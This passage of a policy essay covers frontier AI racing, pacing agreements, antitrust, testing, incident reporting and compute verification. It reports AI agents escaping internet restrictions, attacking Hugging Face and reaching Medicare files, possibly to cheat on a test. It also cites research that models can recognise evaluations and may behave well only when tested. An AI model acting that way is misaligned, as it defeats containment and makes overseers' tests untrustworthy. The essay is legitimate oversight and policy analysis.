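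If µ = 1, two teams with full enmity choose s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero. The same two developers can therefore be safe or reckless, depending on how much each would mind losing to the other. Enmity between American companies is probably moderate. It is greater between American and Chinese companies, and Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

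The most surprising result is that disaster becomes more likely when every team knows every other team's capability. For two teams with full enmity, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, and with half the enmity it rises from zero to 42%. The leading team cuts precautions to stay in front when it can see a rival close behind, and has less reason to do so when it knows nothing about capabilities.

Inspectors meant to make the race safer might therefore make it more dangerous by revealing how close it is. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach. Inspectors might avoid the problem by reporting on precautions and saying as little as possible about capabilities, although a thorough safety test usually reveals both.

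The model leaves out a lot. It has one finish line, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the teams never get a warning. But in 2026, the accidents happened during tests at several companies, and the developers could learn from them and slow down.

### Is anyone trapped?

According to Yeni Şafak, Bengio told the Security Council that "the race is not a law of nature; it is the product of choices" and that governments should not accept the companies' claim to be trapped in it.

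A supporter of the four premises can partly agree with Bengio, since the developers in the example at q = 2% choose freely, though they still end up with −8 each. But his objection also applies to the payoffs, which depend on how much money companies decide to raise, what they promise investors, and who governments decide should pay when an AI system breaks into a hospital. If a law made developers pay for more of the harm they cause, racing would earn them fewer points and more of them would slow down on their own. Bengio wanted binding international rules rather than leaving each company to its conscience.

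Altman went further. Zee News reported him saying that AI companies were not necessarily locked into a race in which they could not slow down, and that they had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. If this is generally true, the second premise fails and the case for a shared rule such as a treaty is weaker.

The companies' pauses in 2026 are the best test of whether acting alone is enough. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company said that this pause lasted two weeks and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training again in late September after another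 agent got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI also shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills in August and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its own *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. On 30 November it announced a longer delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the company moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

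So Altman is right that companies can slow down alone. But most of these pauses lasted only weeks and followed accidents, when continuing would have hurt the company itself. They resemble the cases in the second column of the table, where the danger is high enough that self-interest is sufficient. They also overlapped, so neither company had to pause while its main rival kept going. A year-long pause by one company while the others continued would be a better test, but no leading developer has tried that.

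Amodei called the six weeks "substantial", ABC News reported, because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. By that estimate, Anthropic gave up between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over Chinese models.

The best evidence for the second premise may be the difference between what Anthropic does and what it asks the law to require. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new, more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei proposed that legislation require an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Perhaps Anthropic wants to try out the idea first, but the difference is also what one would expect from a company that would wait two or three months only if its competitors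 had to do the same.

### How the companies came to ask for limits

For years, mostly outsiders wanted AI development to slow down. That changed in June 2026, when Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. They called for a coordinated way for leading developers and governments to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, as Quartz (2026) reported. They wanted this option available because AI might soon design its own successors without people.

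In July, employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 names on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wanted tools, built with international coordination in mind, that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. They were asking for the third and fourth premises to be made true, since nobody yet has a complete way to verify a slowdown. Their signatures are weak evidence about the size of the danger, but they see the work up close, and most gave their names while employed by the companies they wanted to restrain.

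Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. When others called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. AI's growing role in building AI and the attack on Hugging Face changed his mind. He now thinks an extra year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the risk.

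Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its systems and staff. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that the third step includes a possible speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei compared this to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and thought it was on the edge of what is possible.

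Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae contrasted this with the recent resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left over the danger. Amodei's assessment of the danger was almost the same as Coxon's, but letting others watch does not in itself mean slowing down. The training delay in November partly addressed that criticism.

Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-level access. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither reply fully endorsed the plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

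By November, Amodei was asking for legislation covering risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI and a general power to set the pace of frontier AI development. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wanted Dario Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. This is a good question because it separates two positions that sound alike. Someone who would stop if everyone else did is continuing only because of the race. Others would carry on anyway, for the sake of the medicines AI could bring or because they believe careful companies can build it safely, so they want a treaty to slow the race and would oppose one that ended it.

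### Who would lose from a shared rule

Several people in the industry do not believe the third premise, that everyone would be better off. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so a slowdown would hurt its business directly.

Meta's position is less simple. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but he also said that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. In effect, he agreed with Altman that companies can act carefully on their own. Two months later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned against a "handover" of society to AI. VOA reported that Wang wanted researchers to leave the "default path", which is hard to do while developing AI at full speed.

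Smaller developers have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, saw Amodei's plan as one of several recent attempts by Silicon Valley's established companies to shape regulation in their favour. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race to the bottom makes the risks worse, but noted that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning that race, which gave it good reason to suggest that everyone slow down.

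The worked example shows how a developer that is behind could have reason to refuse a shared rule even if the leader were sincere. Suppose the follower would catch up if both raced, gaining 10 points while the leader would lose 10. At q = 2%, the follower would now get +2 if both raced and 0 if both paced, so it would refuse the rule. The leader would get −18 from a race, so it could afford to pay for the follower's consent. Any payment between 2 and 18 points would leave both better off than racing.

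The claim that "all would be better off" is therefore often true only if those in front give something up, for example by sharing safety techniques or letting others use their models or computers. Amodei's plan mostly does the opposite with China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that a slowdown does not let it overtake the United States. That makes sense if the aim is to have time to spare, but it asks China to slow down while it is behind and to stay short of chips. Alberto reported that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the call for pacing as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

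Delay also harms people who are waiting for a cure. Amodei acknowledges this, and wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay means many more deaths, and a shared rule that causes such a delay is worthwhile only if it prevents something worse.

### Competition law

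AI companies have to worry that an agreement between them to improve their products more slowly might be a crime, a concern that doesn't arise when Guterres or Bengio talks about an agreement. Such an agreement superficially resembles a cartel. If two cement makers agreed to produce less, cement would become more expensive and they would be running an illegal cartel.

The American law is section 1 of the Sherman Act. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways. Some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or to limit output for its own sake, are illegal whatever the reason. For others, a court weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Whether a pacing agreement is legal would probably depend on which test applies, because a court that puts it in the first group is unlikely to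 accept a safety argument.

The precedents are not encouraging. Holland & Knight cite a 1978 Supreme Court decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering.

The wording of an agreement would matter too. According to Holland & Knight, a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from joint investment in safety research by companies that each set their own timetable. The second kind of agreement is legally safer because it leaves out the shared pace that supporters of pacing want.

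Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies privately approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, objected that the companies wanted new regulations at the same time. He said the combination would protect them from challengers and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

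PYMNTS reported that some lawmakers had the same worry (*Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

OpenAI said it needed no antitrust waiver. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, disclosed that it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Past and present antitrust enforcers mostly agree that safety work needs no exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division of the Department of Justice, promised a meeting to any frontier company with a concern. He alluded to a model for such cooperation, a 2014 government statement that allows companies to share information about cyberattacks. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the statement concerns technical information about threats and does not necessarily cover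 agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

Amodei and Lehane could therefore both be right. Companies can probably tell each other how an agent escaped, but they take a serious legal risk if they agree to delay training the next one. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

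Four consumers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint consists almost entirely of public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, which may discourage others from requesting one. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they still have to prove that a few friendly posts amount to an agreement.

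Governments can avoid this problem more easily than companies can. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors, but a company that slows down because a law requires it has not made such an agreement. Amodei wrote that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective method because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate. American officials have already shown that they can stop a model. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Competition law is thus a good reason for Congress to act, and for governments rather than companies to negotiate any international limit, but it does not show that a national law would be too weak.

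### Investors

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest such offering on record. Investors who pay that much expect the company to grow quickly. Karpf says Anthropic had been boasting of a potential $30 trillion market.

Some observers suspect that the warnings were part of the sales pitch, since saying that a product is powerful enough to need a treaty also promotes it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for the offering only days before its June call for a way to slow AI development. But Anthropic's researchers had written about these risks for years before it had shares to sell, and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents does not depend on Amodei's motives.

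Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced its training delay, ABC News reported, although under a simple version of the second premise investors would punish a company for slowing down. Investors may have thought that a careful company is less likely to suffer a ruinous accident, or that a six-week delay hardly matters. They may also have had other reasons to buy, since the shares had been on the market for only 11 days and their price was still moving a lot. A one-day rise cannot show that investors would tolerate a year-long delay, especially if a rival used that year to take Anthropic's customers.

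Amodei thinks that competition can also push companies towards safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In his November essay he says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This probably works for cheap measures that employees and customers can see. It should work less well for delay, which is expensive and which a rival can exploit rather than copy. Another difficulty, which Amodei admits, is that the method works best for the company in front, and being in front speeds up the whole field.

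### Promises that outsiders cannot check

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its written pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change writes the second premise into company policy. It also shows that a company can drop a voluntary promise when it no longer wants to keep it.

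Critics have compared Anthropic's words with its conduct ever since. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin that includes the dropped pledge, deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that Anthropic had also made costly decisions in keeping with its principles, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both lists may be accurate, but outsiders cannot easily weigh one against the other because they do not know what Anthropic would have done without its principles.

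Embedded evaluators are supposed to make it possible to check such promises. Amodei wrote that they could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and that the company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and in November it estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic has called for a slowdown and is unlikely to have wanted that result, so the estimate's publication is a good sign that METR is independent.

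If Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks and then worked at the doubled speed METR estimates for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would make as much progress as in 92 weeks at its old speed. The actual delay affects only the first stage of training for one model, so Anthropic can still progress faster than before, even if the delay slows it somewhat.

The companies are giving evaluators less access than their pledges suggested. thezvi reports that evaluators can't see everything an employee would, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR, which claims to take no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of Open Philanthropy now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, who is Amodei's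 sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as another evaluator. Company auditors are also paid by the firms they inspect and are usually honest, but they work under laws that punish them for signing false accounts.

Rivals need more reassurance than the public does. In the last column of the table, each developer had to be at least 50% sure that the other would pace, and would have to judge this from evidence the other allowed it to see. OpenAI might trust METR's assessment of Anthropic, since METR has examined both companies. But a Chinese ministry has little reason to trust an American group that American companies invited in and can ask to leave.

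## What states are asked to agree on

In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked the Security Council for common tests for frontier AI, a system for reporting AI incidents, ways for states to verify one another's commitments, and a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The other three briefers each supported at least one of these requests.

None of the four would slow AI development by itself. A state could accept them all and let its companies build as fast as before, provided they tested their models and reported their accidents. But a later slowdown would probably depend on them. Countries cannot agree to stop at a dangerous level of capability unless they can measure that level and check who has reached it.

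Two days before the Council met, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre published a similar list, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed it at first, but those of the United States, China, Britain and France did not. The leaders who endorsed it want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments would coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and explore creating a UN institution for this work. The leaders did not ask for a slowdown either, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* pointed out.

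### A ban on AI-made biological weapons

Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support. His example was a promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons and not to let anyone else do so, Zee News reported.

States have already made most of that promise. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and has almost 190 members, forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins of kinds or in amounts that have no peaceful justification. The ban applies "whatever their origin or method of production", so it includes a virus designed with AI. Members may not help others make such weapons, and they must prevent anyone from making them on their territory. In 2004, Security Council resolution 1540 obliged every UN member to outlaw biological weapons for terrorists and other private groups.

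The convention has no inspectors, however. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action against itself. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

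Biology is much harder to inspect than nuclear technology. Enriching uranium takes a large plant and a scarce material that inspectors can weigh. Germs grow from a few cells within days, in the same tanks that a vaccine factory uses, and a weapons maker can sterilise the tanks before inspectors arrive. From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that the visits would fail to catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Members still exchange information about their laboratories every year, but nobody checks it. In 2025, Donald Trump promised to help enforce the convention with an AI verification system (Fluegel, 2025).

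A new ban that covered only what governments do themselves would therefore repeat the old one and its weakness. It would add something if it spelled out what a government must do to stop others. That could mean requiring AI developers to block dangerous answers, protect their models from theft, and test whether the models can help with biological weapons.

Open models would make such a ban hard to enforce. Anyone who downloads one can retrain it to answer dangerous questions, and the developer cannot recall the copies. To enforce the ban, a government would have to stop the release of open models above some level of capability in biology. China, whose developers release many of the strongest open models, would have to give up more than the United States. The ban would also have to allow legitimate research, such as work on bird flu.

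Still, Amodei may be right that this is a good place to start. He thinks China might cooperate because preventing AI-made biological weapons is in its own interest, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Developers can gain an advantage over rivals by breaking a promise to pace their work, but a government has nothing to gain from letting a terrorist make a contagious virus that may reach its own cities. That reasoning is weaker for governments' own military laboratories, which other states have had no good way to check since the convention began.

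### Broader red lines

Others had already asked for a much wider set of bans. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. Yoshua Bengio mentioned the appeal to the Council that week. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. The organisers gave examples, such as putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance or letting it copy itself without permission, but left governments to choose the red lines.

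The usual objection is that broad red lines are hard to define. A ban on any AI that copies itself would outlaw ordinary engineering, because online services routinely copy software to new computers as demand rises. A ban on copying without human approval would be better, but someone would have to decide whether a person who told an agent to "keep the service running" had approved each copy. States would disagree more about mass surveillance, since many governments would describe their own version as policing.

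Supporters can reply that treaties often work with vague terms. The Biological Weapons Convention has no list of forbidden germs, and its test of peaceful purpose has lasted through 50 years of new science, partly because nobody has to apply it during an inspection. A vague limit can still have some value by making a practice shameful, but a developer couldn't use it to decide when to stop training a model.

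The signatories will almost certainly miss their deadline. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November 2026 that he wanted the G20, a group of the largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at its November 2027 summit, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Common tests

A red line defined by what a model can do needs a test that gives the same result in the United States and China. Amodei asked the Council for global standards to test models for misuse and loss of control. Sam Altman wanted common ways to measure capabilities and risks. An OpenAI executive told reporters beforehand that these measurements should also cover companies' safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*.

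A state that agreed would have to make its developers submit to the tests, pay for experts who can run them and, in most cases, trust results from abroad. It would also have to decide what happens when a model fails. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes an answer for national law that Amodei had given in a June essay. Under his plan, independent testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power. The government could block or reverse a release if the testers found unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other three.

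Some of the institutions needed for coordination already exist. Britain set up the first national institute for testing frontier AI in 2023, and other countries followed. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed a network of these institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. The institutes compare methods and have run joint exercises in which several of them test the same models. One exercise in 2025 looked at whether AI agents leak private information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

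The members share methods more readily than findings. Britain's institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, but keeps its most sensitive biological tests private because good questions about making a virus partly reveal how to make one. Each institute's access to unreleased models also depends on its arrangements with the companies. OpenAI's *public policy agenda* describes the company's agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary.

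Funding is also uneven. The Associated Press reported that the American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Burnham has offered to share the British institute's expertise with other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This would help governments without testers, though they would then depend on Britain's judgement.

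Common standards matter because small choices can greatly change a test's result. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into a test computer each time it tries. An institute that allows one attempt will record a success rate of 5%. Another that allows 50 independent attempts and counts any success will record 92%. Both measurements would be correct, but they could lead the institutes to opposite decisions about whether to clear the model or block it.

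Testing for loss of control is harder because testers want to show that something almost never happens. To be 95% confident that an agent escapes in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, they need about 3,000 runs without an escape. Even if an agent escapes on average only once in 1,000 runs, a test with 1,200 such agents, like OpenAI's in July, would have about a 70% chance of at least one escape. These figures assume that each agent acts independently, which OpenAI's agents did not.

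They also assume that a model behaves during a test as it does in normal use. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Developers have since replaced those models, and stronger ones may do better. A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

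The July attack on Hugging Face shows that testing can also cause an accident. On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, asked for an international body to set containment standards for models with advanced hacking skills. They wanted developers to cut such models off from outside networks at first, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). An international testing standard that omitted containment could spread the danger to every country that opened a new institute.

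### Incident reporting

Better reporting of accidents had the broadest support of any request, as all four briefers wanted it. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, according to Xinhua. Altman wanted fast and accurate reporting, a system for classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and experts to warn each other about new weaknesses. Amodei limited his request to incidents significant to global security. *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that Finland and other governments made a similar pledge in Paris on 9 November, agreeing with AI companies and researchers to share warnings about serious incidents.

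The obvious model is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government had admitted the accident two days after it happened, and only after radiation set off alarms at a power plant in Sweden.

| | Nuclear convention of 1986 | Proposals for AI |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | An actual or likely release of radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for another state's safety | No agreed definition |
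| Severity | No scale in the convention; a separate one, with seven levels, dates from 1990 | Altman wants incidents classified; no agreed scale |
| Deadline | "Forthwith", with no number of hours | Altman wants reports to be rapid; no agreed number of hours |
| Who must be told | States that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency | Amodei wants countries notified; the October letter proposes an international body |
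| Confidentiality | The reporting state can provide information in confidence | Delangue wants full records shared; the scientists want a registry that eventually becomes public |

The hardest part is defining an incident. In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a definition based on harm, such as injury, property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". If states had to report only harm, they would not have to disclose that an agent had escaped and done nothing, though other developers would want to know. Requiring them to report every hazard would overwhelm the recipient with reports of chatbots giving bad advice.

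The nuclear scale offers a solution because it covers failures of barriers and safety systems at the plant as well as harm to people, so these failures count even if nobody was hurt. An AI scale could likewise rate harm to people, loss of containment and failure of monitoring separately. The attack on Hugging Face would score low for harm to people and high for the other two.

Nuclear treaties have an advantage over AI treaties because radiation drifts across borders, where neighbours can measure it. Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident with its own instruments. An AI agent's visit to a foreign website can look like ordinary traffic, and a government that notices an intruder may not know that it was an AI agent or who was running it. A state that does not report an AI incident is therefore less likely to be exposed, so an AI treaty depends more on honest reporting.

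The 1986 convention binds states, which license their reactors and usually know what happens in them. AI companies learn of incidents before governments do, so a treaty would need national laws requiring companies to report to their government, which would then inform other governments. Such laws are spreading. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and California passed a reporting law in 2025. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt incident-reporting rules for the whole United States, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

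Existing international arrangements mostly cover procedures. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, part of a voluntary scheme, asks developers whether they use incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to identify risks. OpenAI answered yes. A government can learn from this answer that the company uses incident reports, but not what happened in any incident.

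A company will report more freely if its report cannot be used in a lawsuit or reach hackers. American aviation has used this idea since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports of near misses from pilots, who gain some protection from penalties in return. But passengers in a near miss seldom need to act afterwards, while the owner of a computer that an AI agent has entered needs to know at once. A workable rule would probably keep the full report private for a time without delaying the warning to the victim.

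### The Medicare case

The incident that Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Council meeting is a good test of such a rule. On 18 June 2026, in an incident involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Suppose a treaty had required a report within 72 hours, a deadline also used in European privacy law. Whether OpenAI could have met it depends on when the 72 hours start and on the exact day in August, so the table gives the earliest and latest possibilities.

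| The 72 hours start | Report due | Days late on 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| At the event, 18 June | 21 June | 81 |
| At discovery, if on 1 August | 4 August | 37 |
| At discovery, if on 31 August | 3 September | 7 |

OpenAI would have missed the deadline in every case. If the clock started at the event, the deadline would have passed before the company knew that anything had happened. Even an honest developer would have had to notice the access sooner to comply. If the clock started at discovery, OpenAI would have been one to five weeks late, and that delay was within its control.

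Under European privacy law, the reporting deadline runs from when an organisation becomes aware of a breach, and under California's AI law it runs from discovery. That is fairer, but it leaves out the longer part of the delay, the 44 to 74 of the 84 days that passed before OpenAI knew. A deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened that period, and it could even reward a company for looking less carefully. The length of the deadline also matters. Under California's limit of 15 days from discovery, OpenAI would have been on time if it had learned of the access on or after 26 August.

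A better rule would also require developers to look for incidents. If they had to review the records of every agent with internet access within 14 days, OpenAI should have found the access by 2 July and reported it by 5 July, 67 days earlier than it did. Reading the records of thousands of agents is a lot of work, so developers would have to use other AI systems for most of it. The rule would also have to define discovery. If the reporting period starts only when lawyers have confirmed every detail, a company can delay its report for weeks after its engineers first suspect an incident. Starting the period when staff have good reason to believe that an incident occurred would limit this delay.

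The case also raises a problem for definitions based on harm. An agent that reads files without damaging anything may not have caused harm as the OECD defines it, unless the files contained private information about people. A treaty that covered only serious harm might therefore not have required a report, however it set the reporting deadline.

It is also unclear whom OpenAI should have told. It informed the Australian government directly. Under a treaty like the nuclear one, OpenAI would report to the US government, which would then inform the Australian government. If each had 72 hours to pass on the warning, Australia could wait six days after the discovery for a warning that OpenAI could have sent the same day. The company should probably warn the victim and its own government at the same time.

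### Sharing agent traces

Clément Delangue asked for mandatory sharing of full agent traces, which is much more than a notice that something had gone wrong (Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*). A trace is the record of an agent's run, which can include its instructions, its commands, the results it received and its written reasoning.

He had made a similar request in July, when he flew to San Francisco to meet OpenAI's executives. Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’* reports that he asked them to publish the traces of the agents that attacked his company so that all researchers could study them. He also told the Council that similar incidents had happened inside frontier companies months earlier, and that Hugging Face was the first to publicly disclose such an attack.

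The July attack shows why traces are useful. OpenAI first wrote that its models were looking for secret information to cheat on a test, but METR later reached a different conclusion. The two explanations suggest different fixes, and other researchers can judge between them only if they see what the agents did and wrote. A person could review all of this material. Stanciuc puts the number of actions against Hugging Face at about 17,600, which would take about 49 hours at ten seconds each.

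But a full trace of a successful attack is also a set of instructions for repeating it. It may contain stolen passwords, the victim's files and a method for exploiting a flaw that other companies have not yet repaired. Developers also have a commercial objection, because rivals can train their own models on the reasoning in a trace. And the written reasoning may not accurately explain why the model acted, so researchers still have to compare it with the agent's actions.

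Security researchers already face this problem when they find a flaw in someone else's software. They usually tell the maker first and publish later, often after 90 days. With traces, the victim and a trusted group of investigators could likewise receive everything immediately, and the public could get an edited version after the repairs. This would be less open than Delangue wants, since somebody would have to choose the investigators, but outsiders would still learn far more than they do from a company's own summary.

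### What inspectors could verify

Amodei also asked for verification systems that would let states assess frontier AI and check each other's promises. To take part, a state would have to declare its large data centres, admit inspectors or monitoring devices, and let foreigners examine models it may regard as military secrets. No state has agreed to this for AI.

Training a frontier model takes so much hardware that it is hard to hide. A treaty might, for example, cover every training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold the US government used in 2023. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of that period, manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so a run at the threshold would take about 29,000 chips for 100 days. With cooling, the chips would draw some 40 megawatts, about as much electricity as 30,000 American homes. Data centers that large are visible in satellite images,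 and power companies know who is using the electricity. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could also register who buys them, though they have no complete record of the chips already sold.

Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know what its chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) suggested that chips could occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would hand over a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check whether they get the same snapshots. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues (2025) proposed adding a secure processor that could enforce agreed rules on the chips themselves.

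*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) is a broader survey that identifies six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protection programmes. If the approaches were fully independent and each missed half of all violations, all six together would miss fewer than 2%. But the survey also found that engineers have yet to build many of the devices or test them against someone determined to cheat. States could start counting chips and interviewing staff now, but they could not yet rely on the more ambitious methods.

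All six approaches are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips. A developer can give a finished model extra training with far fewer. Using 1% of the computing power of the run in the example would take only 290 chips for the same 100 days, and they would fit in one room of an ordinary data centre. This training can teach a model new skills or remove its safeguards. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given capability each year, so any fixed threshold will gradually let more dangerous models through.

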